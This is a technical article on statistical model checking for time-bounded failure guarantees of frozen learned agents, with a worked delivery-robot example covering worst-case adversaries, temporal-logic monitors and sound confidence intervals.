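# Time-bounded failure guarantees for learned agents by statistical model checking with learned adversaries

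## What a time-bounded failure guarantee claims

A time-bounded failure guarantee is a claim that the probability of a system failing within a given time is at most a given number. Engineers make such claims about communication protocols, networks and safety devices. A typical example, from Kwiatkowska and Parker, is that the maximum probability of an airbag failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds is at most one in a million. "Maximum" means that the bound must hold however the undetermined parts of the system and its surroundings might behave.

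Under a time-bounded failure guarantee, a learned agent fails within T steps with probability at most b, whatever its environment does. A learned agent is a program that acquired its behaviour through training, usually a neural network, and T is called the horizon. Testers cannot read b off the network's weights, and an exact calculation over all the situations the agent may meet is rarely feasible, so they rely on simulation. They run the agent many times, count the failures and compute a bound from the count, a technique known as statistical model checking (SMC). Another program has to simulate the environment during these runs, and a mild environment would make the agent look safer than it is, so testers train this program, the learned adversary, to make failure as likely as possible.

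Running the agent against one adversary gives a bound on its failure probability against that adversary only. Extending the bound to all adversaries requires a further argument with its own assumptions.

### The agent and its environment in one model

A run is one execution of the agent in its environment, recorded as a sequence of states and choices. A state describes everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, possibly with some randomness. A policy is frozen when its weights and settings no longer change, so the agent follows the same rule in testing and in use.

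The standard model for such a system is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define an MDP by a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a table of probabilities and labels that mark the states of interest. At each step, an action is chosen from those available in the current state, and then chance selects the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The model does not specify how the action is chosen. The uses that Forejt and colleagues list for this openness include representing an environment whose behaviour is unknown.

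Readers who know MDPs from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, will expect the choices to belong to the agent. Here they belong to the environment. A small example shows how that comes about. A delivery robot moves through a hall in which there is one bystander. The robot is Normal (N), Disoriented (D) or Failed (F), and a failed robot stays failed. It starts in N and the horizon is three steps. At each step the bystander either crosses the robot's path or crowds it, with these results:

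| State | Bystander's choice | Next state N | Next state D | Next state F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | cross | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| N | crowd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | cross | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| D | crowd | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| F | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table doesn't list the robot's decisions, but every number in it depends on them. Suppose that when someone crosses, the policy brakes nine times in ten and swerves otherwise. Suppose also that braking ends in failure 1% of the time and swerving 11% of the time. The chance of failure is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02, which is the entry in the table. This calculation averages over the policy's choices in the same way as over any other source of chance, such as a slippery floor.

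*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this step. It starts with a two-player game in which the next state depends on both players' actions. When one player's policy is fixed, its action in each state is drawn from a fixed distribution, known or unknown, and averaging over that draw leaves a model with one decision-maker, the opponent. The same reduction holds for attackers with other powers. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for any fixed policy, the most an attacker can achieve equals the optimal value of a suitably constructed MDP. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats the fixed agent as part of the dynamics of the attacker's environment.

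These works mostly measure an attack by discounted reward, in which later gains count for less. A failure guarantee can be expressed in the same framework by changing the score. Each run scores one if it fails within T steps and zero otherwise, with no discount, so the average score is the probability of failure within T steps.

The guarantee depends on the policy being frozen. If the robot kept learning in the hall, the 0.02 in the table would drift, and a bound computed from it would no longer describe the robot. Gleave and colleagues note that in safety-critical systems it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining might introduce new faults. A frozen policy may still carry memory from one step to the next, as many networks do, but then the state must include that memory.

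### Adversaries and the worst case

With the policy frozen, only the bystander's choices remain open, and the probability of failure is undefined until those choices are specified. *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms* (Lynch, Saias and Segala, 1994) illustrates the difficulty with a system that has two possible first steps. One leads to a certain state with probability 1/2, and the other leads there with probability 1/3. The probability of reaching that state depends on which step the system takes, and the model alone does not determine that.

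An adversary is a rule that settles such choices. Forejt and colleagues define it generally as a rule that takes the run so far and returns an action, or probabilities for choosing among actions. Once the adversary is fixed, only chance remains, and the system becomes a Markov chain, in which every run has a definite probability. The literature also calls an adversary a scheduler, a strategy or a policy. "Scheduler" comes from distributed computing, where the open choice is often which of several processes moves next. Lynch and colleagues trace "adversary" to the habit of picturing the rule as thwarting the system's efforts to reach its goals, but the definition doesn't require malice, and a bystander who wanders about at random also counts as an adversary.

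Their paper is also an early source of time-bound statements that hold against every adversary. In the basic form, a system that starts from any state in one set, under any adversary in a stated class, reaches a second set of states within time t with probability at least p. Chaining two such statements adds their times and multiplies their probabilities. Lynch and colleagues applied the method to the dining philosophers problem, in which each process in a ring needs the resources on both sides of it, which it shares with its neighbors. They showed that for one randomized algorithm, whenever some process is trying to get its resources, some process succeeds within time 13 with probability at least 1/8. The result holds even if the adversary knows the entire past, including coin flips, provided that no process waits longer than one unit of time between steps.

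The theorem's lower bound on the probability of success is easy to convert into a failure guarantee, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure. If failure means that no process succeeds within time 13, then by the theorem its probability is at most 7/8 under every adversary in the class.

The failure event is the set of runs that count as failures, defined precisely enough that the first T steps of a run decide the matter. Verification researchers usually write it in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what happens and when. For the robot it is the set of runs that reach F by the third step. The worst-case failure probability is then

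p\* = sup over permitted adversaries σ of Pr_σ(failure within T steps).

Here Pr_σ is the probability under adversary σ, and "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that none of these probabilities exceeds. In a finite model such as the robot's, with every adversary permitted, some adversary attains the supremum, so it is a maximum. In larger models, adversaries may only come arbitrarily close to it. The claim covers only permitted adversaries, and choosing which to permit is a modelling decision. In the robot's model, the bystander can cross or crowd, but the claim does not cover a bystander who trips the robot.

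The guarantee "fails within T steps with probability at most b, whatever the environment does" is the inequality p\* ≤ b.

### The robot's exact worst case

For a model this small, p\* can be computed by hand. The method is backward induction: begin with the last step and work towards the start. Write V_k(s) for the highest probability of failure that any bystander can cause from state s with k steps left. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 in F and 0 in N and D. For every further step,

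V_k(s) = max over choices a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the table's probability of moving from s to s′ after choice a. In words: for each choice, average the values of the possible next states, then keep the larger average. These are the equations that Forejt and colleagues give for events with a step limit, in the version for maximum probabilities.

With one step left, crossing in N causes failure with probability 0.02. Crowding in N can't cause failure, because the disorientation comes too late to do damage. In D, crossing also causes failure with probability 0.02, but crowding causes it with probability 0.4. The worst-case failure probabilities are therefore 0.02 from N and 0.4 from D.

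With two steps left in N, the order reverses, and crowding gives the higher failure probability. Crossing gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396. Crowding gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21, because half the time it leaves the robot disoriented with one step left. From D with two steps left, crowding gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.412.

With three steps left in N, crossing gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.21 = 0.2258 and crowding gives 0.5 × 0.412 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.311.

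| Steps left | From N: cross | From N: crowd | Worst from N | From D: cross | From D: crowd | Worst from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.0396 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.2258 | 0.311 | 0.311 | – | – | – |

The robot starts in N, so its worst-case failure probability over three steps is 0.311. The bystander achieves this by crossing when the robot is normal with one step left and crowding otherwise. The bystander's best choice therefore depends on the time left as well as the robot's state.

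Adding the probabilities of all runs that end in failure with this bystander gives the same number, 0.311. These runs are of four kinds. The robot can go from N to D and fail at the second step (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), or recover from D and fail when the bystander crosses at the last step (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.006). It can also stay normal for one step, become disoriented at the second and fail at the third (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1), or stay normal for two steps and fail at the third (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005).

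A bystander cannot do better by remembering the whole run or by tossing coins. Once the state and the number of steps left are fixed, the earlier part of the run has no influence on what follows. Tossing a coin only gives a weighted average of the two choices' values, which cannot exceed the larger value. The calculation therefore covers every bystander who is limited to crossing and crowding. The bystander has to decide in five situations (N with three steps left, and N or D with two or one), so there are 32 different rules based on state and time. Backward induction needs only ten short sums instead of a comparison of all 32 rules. The calculation is harder for realistic agents because the table has far too many rows or is unavailable.

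The example also shows why the claim needs a horizon. Crossing has a 0.02 chance of failure from either live state, and repeated crowding eventually leads to D, where each choice has at least a 0.02 chance of failure. Given unlimited time, the robot fails with probability one whatever the bystander does, so no bound below one holds.

### Sampling luck and the environment's choices

Testers can often run a simulator even when nobody can write the table down. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) proposes a verification procedure that needs only a simulator. The procedure uses acceptance sampling, a method from statistics, to check whether each simulated run satisfies a property and to keep drawing runs until there are enough results to decide whether the property's probability is above or below a threshold. The properties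 have a time limit because each simulation has to end. In a talk on this method, Younes gave the example of a claim that a workstation cluster's quality of service drops below the minimum within 50 time units with probability at most 0.1.

Younes and Simmons let the user control how often a procedure that relies on samples gives a wrong answer. One parameter limits the probability of rejecting a true claim, and another limits the probability of accepting a false one, which is the dangerous error for a failure guarantee. These limits hold outside a narrow band around the threshold, where the user agrees to accept either answer.

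SMC can also estimate the probability directly. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) describes the estimate as the proportion of independent runs that satisfy the property. Its quality is usually stated as a margin ε, the statistical error allowed, and a confidence 1−δ, the probability that the procedure's stated bound is correct.

All this assumes that each run has a definite probability, which is true only after an adversary has settled the open choices. Legay and colleagues say that SMC does not apply to an MDP until something resolves those choices. In *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012) pose the remaining problem of deciding whether the probability of bad behaviour stays at or below a threshold for all schedulers. In their view, checking isolated schedulers gives no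 significant insight into the worst one, so they search for a scheduler that makes the bad behaviour as likely as possible and apply SMC to the MDP under that scheduler.

The full guarantee therefore contains two quantifiers of different kinds. With b as the bound that a procedure computes from its runs, it says:

Pr_samples( for every permitted adversary σ, Pr_σ(failure within T steps) ≤ b ) ≥ 1−δ.

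The outer probability is over the random numbers that the simulator draws during the tests. The inner "for every" covers the environment's choices, which are not assigned probabilities. A confidence of 99% means that the procedure, repeated from scratch many times, would produce a false bound at most one time in a hundred. It does not mean that the bound holds for 99% of bystanders, or that the worst bystander turns up once in a hundred deliveries. SMC against a single adversary supports a weaker statement, which replaces "every permitted adversary" with that one adversary.

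The robot example shows the two kinds of error separately. Suppose a tester has the worst bystander in the simulator but makes only five runs. The chance of seeing no failure is 0.689⁵, about 16%, and a tester who then concluded that the robot is safe would be wrong. More runs make this mistake unlikely. Now suppose the simulated bystander always crosses. The probability of failure is then 1 − 0.98³, about 0.059, and a tester can estimate it almost perfectly with a million runs. The worst-case probability is still 0.311, and more runs against the same bystander won't reduce the gap of about 0.25.

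A bound is sound if it holds with its stated confidence whenever its stated assumptions hold. For the robot, with all bystanders who cross or crowd permitted, a sound method must not report a bound below 0.311, except with the small probability δ that its confidence statement allows. A bound of 0.4 is true but loose, while a bound of 0.25 is false, regardless of how many runs were used to compute it.

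## Specifying the failure, the horizon and the adversary's powers

Before simulating any runs, an analyst has to specify which runs count as failures, how long a run lasts and what the environment may do. Changing any of these changes p\*, often by more than the sampling error of a few thousand runs.

### From a requirement to an event

The requirement "the robot must not collide" is too vague to define an event. It doesn't specify whether brushing against a sleeve is a collision, whether the ban lasts three steps or all day, or whether a collision on the last step counts. Engineers use labels to define a collision. Labels are yes-or-no facts that a program can read off a single state, such as "failed" or "disoriented". Engineers use temporal logic to specify the timing.

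Henriques and colleagues use bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL). Its formulas start from labels, combine them with "not" and "or" (which together also give "and"), and add three operators with a step limit n:

- eventually≤n φ: φ holds now or at some point within the next n steps.
- always≤n φ: φ holds now and at each of the next n steps.
- φ until≤n ψ: ψ holds now or within n steps, and φ holds at every step before that.

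Papers usually write F, G and U for these operators, but F already stands for the robot's failed state. The limit n counts moves, so a formula with limit 3 covers four states, including the starting one. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) uses the same logic with limits in real time, for claims such as "the ignition succeeds within 1 ms".

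Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ on whether φ must still hold at the state where ψ becomes true. Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, require φ only at the states before it. The formal definition in Henriques and colleagues requires φ at that state too. Under this stricter definition, "(not failed) until≤3 failed" is never true, because no state is both failed and not failed, so a tester would count zero failures in any number of runs. The examples below follow Wang and colleagues.

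Two properties of the robot show what the notation can separate:

- eventually≤3 failed. The robot fails within three steps. This is the event whose worst case is 0.311.
- (not disoriented) until≤3 failed. The robot fails within three steps without becoming disoriented first.

The worst bystander for failure without disorientation always crosses, and causes that event with probability 0.059. The bystander who causes plain failure with probability 0.311 causes this narrower event with probability only 0.005. An adversary trained on one event may therefore be nearly harmless for another, even in the same hall.

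### Building the monitor

A monitor reads a run state by state and reports whether the event has occurred. One way to build it is progression, which rewrites the formula after each observed state. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) describes the rewritten formula as what remains to be checked. For φ until≤n ψ, the verdict is yes if ψ holds in the current state. If ψ does not hold, the verdict is no when φ also fails or n is 0. Otherwise, φ until≤(n−1) ψ remains to be checked.

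Applied to "(not disoriented) until≤3 failed", the rule gives a monitor with six states, namely four obligations and two verdicts:

| Remaining obligation | Reads N | Reads D | Reads F |
|---|---|---|---|
| until≤3 | until≤2 | no | yes |
| until≤2 | until≤1 | no | yes |
| until≤1 | until≤0 | no | yes |
| until≤0 | no | no | yes |

On the run N, N, F, the monitor moves to until≤2, then until≤1, then "yes". On N, D, F, it reaches "no" at the second state, although the robot later fails. Henriques and colleagues call the shortest initial part of a run that determines the verdict the minimal sufficient prefix, and a simulator can stop there.

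The same rewriting handles every BLTL formula, though nested formulas can produce many more obligations. (Some failures need monitors richer than finite automata.) If the tester pairs each state of the system with the state of the monitor, any such event becomes the event of reaching "yes". This pairing can make the model much larger. Wang and colleagues avoid it by using only formulas without nesting, for which the only extra information the calculation needs is the number of steps left.

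### What a finite horizon settles and hides

Without step limits, a monitor may never reach a verdict. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes the usual monitors for unbounded temporal logic, which output "true", "false" or "don't know yet". For the property "the robot never fails", the output is still "don't know yet" after a million steps without a failure. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) attributes the difficulty to observers seeing only the beginning of an endless behaviour, which is enough to settle some properties but not others. For example, no finite run could confirm or refute a requirement that the robot return to its dock infinitely often.

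If every temporal operator has a time limit, each run can be decided by a known step. When limits are nested, their sum gives that step. In one benchmark of Henriques and colleagues, two robots must each stay on safe ground until they pick up an object within 30 steps, and then stay safe until they meet within another 30, so 60 steps are enough to decide every run. For limits in real time, Zuliani and colleagues also require that a system cannot make infinitely many moves in a finite time, since otherwise a simulation could run forever without reaching the deadline.

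The price is that the claim is silent about step T+1. For the robot, backward induction gives these worst cases:

| Horizon T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case failure probability | 0.020 | 0.210 | 0.311 | 0.503 | 0.777 |

At T = 1 crowding looks harmless, and a tester cannot scale that result to a longer horizon. Treating 0.02 as a risk per step gives 0.059 for three steps, less than a fifth of the true figure. T has to be at least as long as the slowest route from a cause to the failure that matters. Engineers have to find that route by studying the system, because tests with a shorter horizon cannot reveal it.

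It helps to look at the whole curve of failure probability against the horizon T. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* that their exact calculations yield the probability for every limit up to the chosen one without extra computation. Simulation against a single adversary doesn't give the same curve, because the adversary that is worst for T = 10 need not be worst for T = 3. At a very long horizon, the bound is true but nearly worthless, as the last column shows. Claims about a long service life therefore often rest on many short episodes, which need a separate argument.

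### What the adversary may remember

A memoryless adversary uses only the current state. A time-dependent adversary also uses the number of steps left, and a history-dependent adversary may use the entire run so far. Each class contains the one before it, so the highest failure probability cannot decrease from one class to the next.

The robot has four deterministic memoryless adversaries. Two of them cross in N, never meet a disoriented robot and reach 0.059. Crowding in N and crossing in D reaches only 0.015. Crowding everywhere is the best of the four:

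0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.300.

The optimal bystander, which achieves 0.311, differs from the best memoryless one only in that it crosses if the robot is in N at the last step. A memoryless bystander cannot do this without also crossing at the start, which weakens the attack overall. Henriques and colleagues search only among memoryless adversaries, and on this robot such a search could find at most 0.300. It would therefore not refute a claimed bound of 0.305, even though the true worst case is 0.311. Adding the number of remaining steps to the state lets a memoryless adversary reach 0.311.

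In an example from Hahn and Hartmanns with the same pattern, the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.25 with a cost limit of 0, 0.4 with a limit of 1, and 1 with no limit. For larger finite limits, the best adversary retries the risky route until one unit of cost is left, then switches to a fallback. With no limit, a memoryless adversary suffices, as it does for reaching a set of states in any finite MDP.

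The gap can be much wider. Legay and colleagues give an example with two states, s₀ and s₁. In s₀, one action makes staying likelier and the other makes moving to s₁ likelier. The event requires the system to move to s₁ at once, return to s₀ and then stay there for a stated time. A memoryless adversary has to use the same rule whenever the system is in s₀. Suppose that the actions lead to staying with probability 0.9 and 0.1, that s₁ always leads back to s₀, and that the system has to stay for one step after its return. If the adversary always takes the same action, the event has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, whichever action it is. Choosing by a fair coin toss at each step in s₀ raises this to 0.25, but an adversary with memory reaches 0.81 by favouring the move first and staying after the return.

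Counting steps works as well as remembering the run in this example, but not for every event. Suppose the event is that the robot becomes disoriented exactly once in three steps. If the robot is in N at the last step, the bystander should crowd if the robot has not yet been disoriented and cross if it has. The state and the step count are the same in both cases, so the bystander needs to remember whether the robot has been disoriented.

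| Deterministic adversary | Uses | Failure within 3 steps | Disoriented exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | state | 0.300 | 0.725 |
| Time-dependent | state, steps left | 0.311 | 0.750 |
| History-dependent | whole run | 0.311 | 0.875 |

If the state includes the state of a monitor that records whether disorientation has occurred, the missing memory is restored and a time-dependent adversary is again as strong as any. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) proves that, for events with a step limit, deterministic adversaries that use the history suffice if each state offers finitely many choices. With infinitely many choices, the worst case may be a limit that no adversary attains, as in the paper's two-step example, where the supremum is 1.

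In continuous time, the corresponding information is the location and the time. *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games* (2010) proves that these are sufficient for reaching a goal by a deadline. If some states last longer than others, the number of moves is a poor measure of elapsed time. *Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (2010) notes that the sequence of states then carries more information about the remaining time than its length does.

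### What the adversary controls, sees and foresees

The bystander controls only whether to cross or crowd, but in other models the adversary controls the probabilities. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, in *Adversarial Robustness of AI Agents Acting in Probabilistic Environments*, consider an adversary that makes the smallest change to the environment's transition probabilities that causes a previously satisfied property to fail. In the hall, this would mean making the floor slightly more slippery. Their early tool handles two time steps, and they leave attacks that adapt over time to future work.

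An adversary's information can matter as much as its control. D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues (2017), in *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata*, study this for models with timers that run out after random delays. In their opening example, two timers start together, each with a delay drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the adversary must predict which will run out first. The standard mathematical treatment draws the delays at the start and stores them in the state. An adversary that sees the complete state therefore predicts correctly with probability 1, while one that cannot see the future does so with probability 1/2. The literature calls the first kind prophetic.

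D'Argenio and colleagues prove that when adversaries cannot see the stored delays, those that use the full history are strictly strongest, followed by those that use the current timer readings, then the total elapsed time, and finally the location alone. In one of their models, history raises the probability from 1/2 to 1. In another, knowing the elapsed time raises it from about 0.708 to about 0.771. These differences appear even without a deadline, where an adversary in an ordinary MDP would need no memory. If the adversary can see the stored delays along with the timer readings, memory adds nothing, because the current state already contains everything relevant.

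A wider class of adversaries can also be harder to search. D'Argenio and colleagues sampled 10,000 adversaries from each class. In one model, an adversary that can see future delays could reach probability 1, but the best one they sampled from that class reached about 0.79.

A test can give the adversary foresight by accident, for instance if a learned adversary can read the simulator's random-number generator. If the bystander could see, before each step, what crossing and crowding would each lead to, with the two outcomes drawn independently, the worst case over three steps would rise from 0.311 to 0.341. A bound of 0.341 still holds for bystanders without foresight, but the robot may fail an acceptance test because of an attack that nobody could carry out.

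### Whom the adversary stands for

The word "adversary" is used for quite different things, one of which is an intelligent opponent. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer virus spreading through a network. If the virus moves between machines at random with known probabilities, an ordinary Markov chain gives the risk to a target machine. If it can choose its next victim to get past a protective barrier, that estimate may be far too low. For an opponent who watches and plans, the permitted class of strategies should include every rule based on information the opponent could obtain, including the clock and the history. It is safe to exclude only strategies that rely on foreseeing truly random outcomes.

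The adversary may also stand for nature, an environment that has no aim but whose behaviour nobody has modelled. Here the class of adversaries can leave out physically impossible reactions. For example, a bystander who never notices the robot's condition can only follow a schedule of moves fixed in advance. This restriction gives only a limited reduction, because the schedule "crowd, crowd, crowd" still reaches a failure probability of 0.300. A larger reduction requires knowledge of how people behave. If each bystander tossed a fair coin at every step, the failure probability would be 0.116, but that figure depends on the coin-toss assumption and is no longer a guarantee against all possible behaviour of the environment.

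Finally, the adversary may represent what the modeller doesn't know. Hahn and Hartmanns list unquantified uncertainty and abstraction among the sources of open choices in an MDP. Suppose the people in this hall have one fixed habit, either crossing or crowding, and the modeller doesn't know which. The class then has two members, at 0.059 and 0.300, and an adversary that switches between habits does something the modeller has already ruled out. Restricting the class is riskier when the open choices come from abstraction. If the modeller has merged wet and dry floors into one state, whether the floor is wet may depend on where the robot has been, and a memoryless class could leave out the real hall.

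Choosing the class is therefore a trade-off. If the bystander may also trip the robot, and tripping always causes failure, then p\* is 1, which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy the robot. If the bystander may only cross, p\* is 0.059, which is also correct but doesn't apply to a hall where people crowd. It is usually better to restrict what the adversary can do than what it can know, because physical limits are easier to check than a person's memory or attention. The theorem of Lynch and colleagues restricts the adversary in this way by limiting waiting times. For the robot, a designer might allow at most two crowding moves in three steps, which lowers the worst case from 0.311 to 0.226. Allowing at most one lowers it to 0.059, because disorienting the robot and then exploiting its disorientation takes two such moves. The designer needs evidence for such a limit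 from the hall itself, such as barriers or records of how people move there, because the simulator contains only the bystanders someone put into it.

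## Bounding failure against one fixed adversary

Once the agent and the adversary are both frozen, every run fails with the same unknown probability p, and counting failures is like counting heads from a biased coin. Testers turn the count into an upper limit on p in five steps:

1. Freeze the agent's policy and the adversary, so that neither learns from one run to the next.
2. Fix the failure event, the horizon T, the confidence 1−δ and the number of runs N (or a rule for stopping) before looking at any result.
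3. Start each run from the initial state with new random numbers, and simulate until the monitor reaches a verdict.
4. Record 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
5. Compute an upper limit u from the number of failures k.

The result is the statement that, against this adversary, the agent fails within T steps with probability at most u, with confidence 1−δ.

Testers should choose the adversary deliberately, because the software may otherwise choose one for them. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, note that many SMC tools pick at random, with equal probabilities, wherever a model leaves a choice open. Given the robot's table, such a tool would simulate a bystander who tosses a fair coin at every step, and its estimate would settle near 0.116, well below the worst case of 0.311.

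### How many runs

The simplest sample-size formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let X be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not, and let p̂ be the proportion of failures in N runs. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality and the independence of the runs give

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · (E[e^(s(X−p))])^N.

Hoeffding's lemma limits the expectation on the right to e^(s²/8) for any quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 4ε, which makes the product as small as possible, yields e^(−2Nε²). The same limit holds for errors in the other direction, so p̂ is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

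N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 26,492 runs. A failure guarantee needs only an upper limit, so ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ), which reduces the number to 23,026. Halving ε quadruples N, but raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% less than triples it, from 26,492 to 72,544 runs under the original formula. The number of runs does not depend on the number of states or the size of the neural network, although larger systems take longer to simulate.

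If a tester runs the robot 26,492 times against the bystander who always crosses and counts 1,558 failures, the proportion of failures is 0.0588, and Hoeffding's interval extends from 0.049 to 0.069. The interval's width does not depend on the number of failures, although a proportion near 0 or 1 varies much less from sample to sample than one near 1/2.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses this. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2 (or δ, if the tester wants only an upper limit). The true p exceeds this limit only if the tester has drawn one of the unusually low counts, which have a total probability of at most δ/2. Because the argument uses the exact binomial distribution, it holds for every N and p. For the 1,558 failures, the 99% interval runs from about 0.055 to 0.063, well under half the width of Hoeffding's.

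Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for estimating probabilities. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, they calculate that it needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality. It needs the most runs when the proportion is one half.

The difference is greatest when no run fails. N clean runs have probability (1−p)^N, so the upper limit solves (1−u)^N = δ:

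u = 1 − δ^(1/N), or roughly 3/N at 95% confidence.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, a tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) runs without a failure, which rounds up to 2,995. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million such runs for the same claim. A tester who allows for one failure needs 4,742 runs and has to decide on this allowance in advance. Both methods give weak bounds for very small samples. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of five throws of a die without a one. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.55 on the probability of a one, and Clopper-Pearson would give 0.45.

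### Intervals that miss too often

A method's coverage is the probability that its interval contains the true value of p. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated confidence for every possible p. Many common methods reach that confidence only on average over all values of p, and their coverage tends to fall short when p is near 0, the range that matters for a failure guarantee.

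The textbook Wald interval is p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1−p̂)/N), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It treats the observed proportion as normally distributed, which is a good approximation only when the sample contains plenty of failures. If there are none, the interval shrinks to the single point 0. If an agent that fails in 1% of runs is tested on 100 runs, the sample contains no failures with probability 0.99^100, about 37%, and the interval then excludes the true value. Coverage is therefore about 63% instead of 95%, and nearly all the errors make the agent look safer than it is.

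Budde and colleagues also list the Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals as unsound. A version of Wilson's interval with a continuity correction comes closer, but it still falls slightly short for high confidence levels and for p near 0 or 1. The following one-sided 95% limits after 1,000 clean runs show what is at stake:

| Method | Upper limit | Chance of 1,000 clean runs if p equals that limit |
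|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 | 100% |
| Wilson | 0.0027 | 6.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0030 | 5% |
| Hoeffding | 0.0387 | practically 0 |

A 95% limit is sound only if the last column is at most 5%. Wilson's limit narrowly fails this test, and Wald's fails it so badly that it is useless. Hoeffding's limit is sound but about thirteen times as high as necessary.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current SMC tools. For a fixed number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities, and three of those five used the wasteful Hoeffding type. Of the ten tools that let the user set the precision instead, only two used a sound method. Budde and colleagues also computed intervals 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems, using 1,000 runs per interval and a stated confidence of 95%. The problems concerned expected rewards, not failure probabilities. The coverage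 of normal intervals was below 95% by a statistically significant amount on ten of the 44 problems, and the lowest coverage was 90.8%. On a small model built around a rare, high reward, the normal interval's coverage fell to about 39% with 500 runs, which is also the chance that an outcome of probability 1/1,000 occurs at least once in 500 runs.

### Stopping early

Simulations can be slow, and a tester would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows this, and Younes and Simmons built their acceptance sampling on it. The user names two values on either side of the threshold. To test whether the robot's failure probability is below 0.1, they might be 0.08 and 0.12. After each run, the tester updates the ratio

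probability of the results so far if p = 0.12 / probability of the results so far if p = 0.08.

The tester tracks the ratio of the results' probability under a failure rate of 0.12 to their probability under 0.08. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.12/0.08 = 1.5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.88/0.92 ≈ 0.957. The tester rejects the claim when the ratio reaches 100 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/100. Every sequence of results that leads to acceptance is therefore at least 100 times as probable under 0.08 as under 0.12. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 under 0.08, so they add up to at most 0.01 under 0.12. The probability of accepting an agent that fails 12% of the time or more is thus at most 0.01, however often the tester checks the ratio.

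If no run fails, the test accepts after 104 runs. Against the bystander who always crosses, it needs about 260 runs on average, because the true failure probability of 0.059 is well below the band between 0.08 and 0.12. If the true probability is near 0.1, the average rises to about 1,200 runs, roughly as many as a fixed-size test needs for the same error limits. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound only if the user treats the band as the permitted error. The test also checks only one threshold and doesn't give a value for b, so a tester who wants to know how low the bound could go needs an interval.

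Ordinary confidence intervals can overstate confidence when the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 runs to show that an agent's failure probability is below 0.001, and one run fails. The tester then extends the test to 4,742 runs, sees no further failure and reports 95% confidence. One failure in 4,742 runs would support that claim if the tester had planned 4,742 runs from the start. But an agent whose failure probability is exactly 0.001 has a 5.0% chance of no failures in the first 2,995 runs, and a 2.6% chance of one failure in those runs and none in the extension. The procedure therefore wrongly certifies this agent 7.6% of the time, and each further extension adds to the error.

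The same flaw affects tools that use Chow and Robbins's scheme, which computes an interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. The width depends on the proportion of failures seen so far, so a lucky streak with few failures makes the interval both low and narrow, which triggers the stop. Budde and colleagues found coverage as low as 72% for this scheme on their benchmarks. Replacing the normal interval with a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run does not make the scheme sound.

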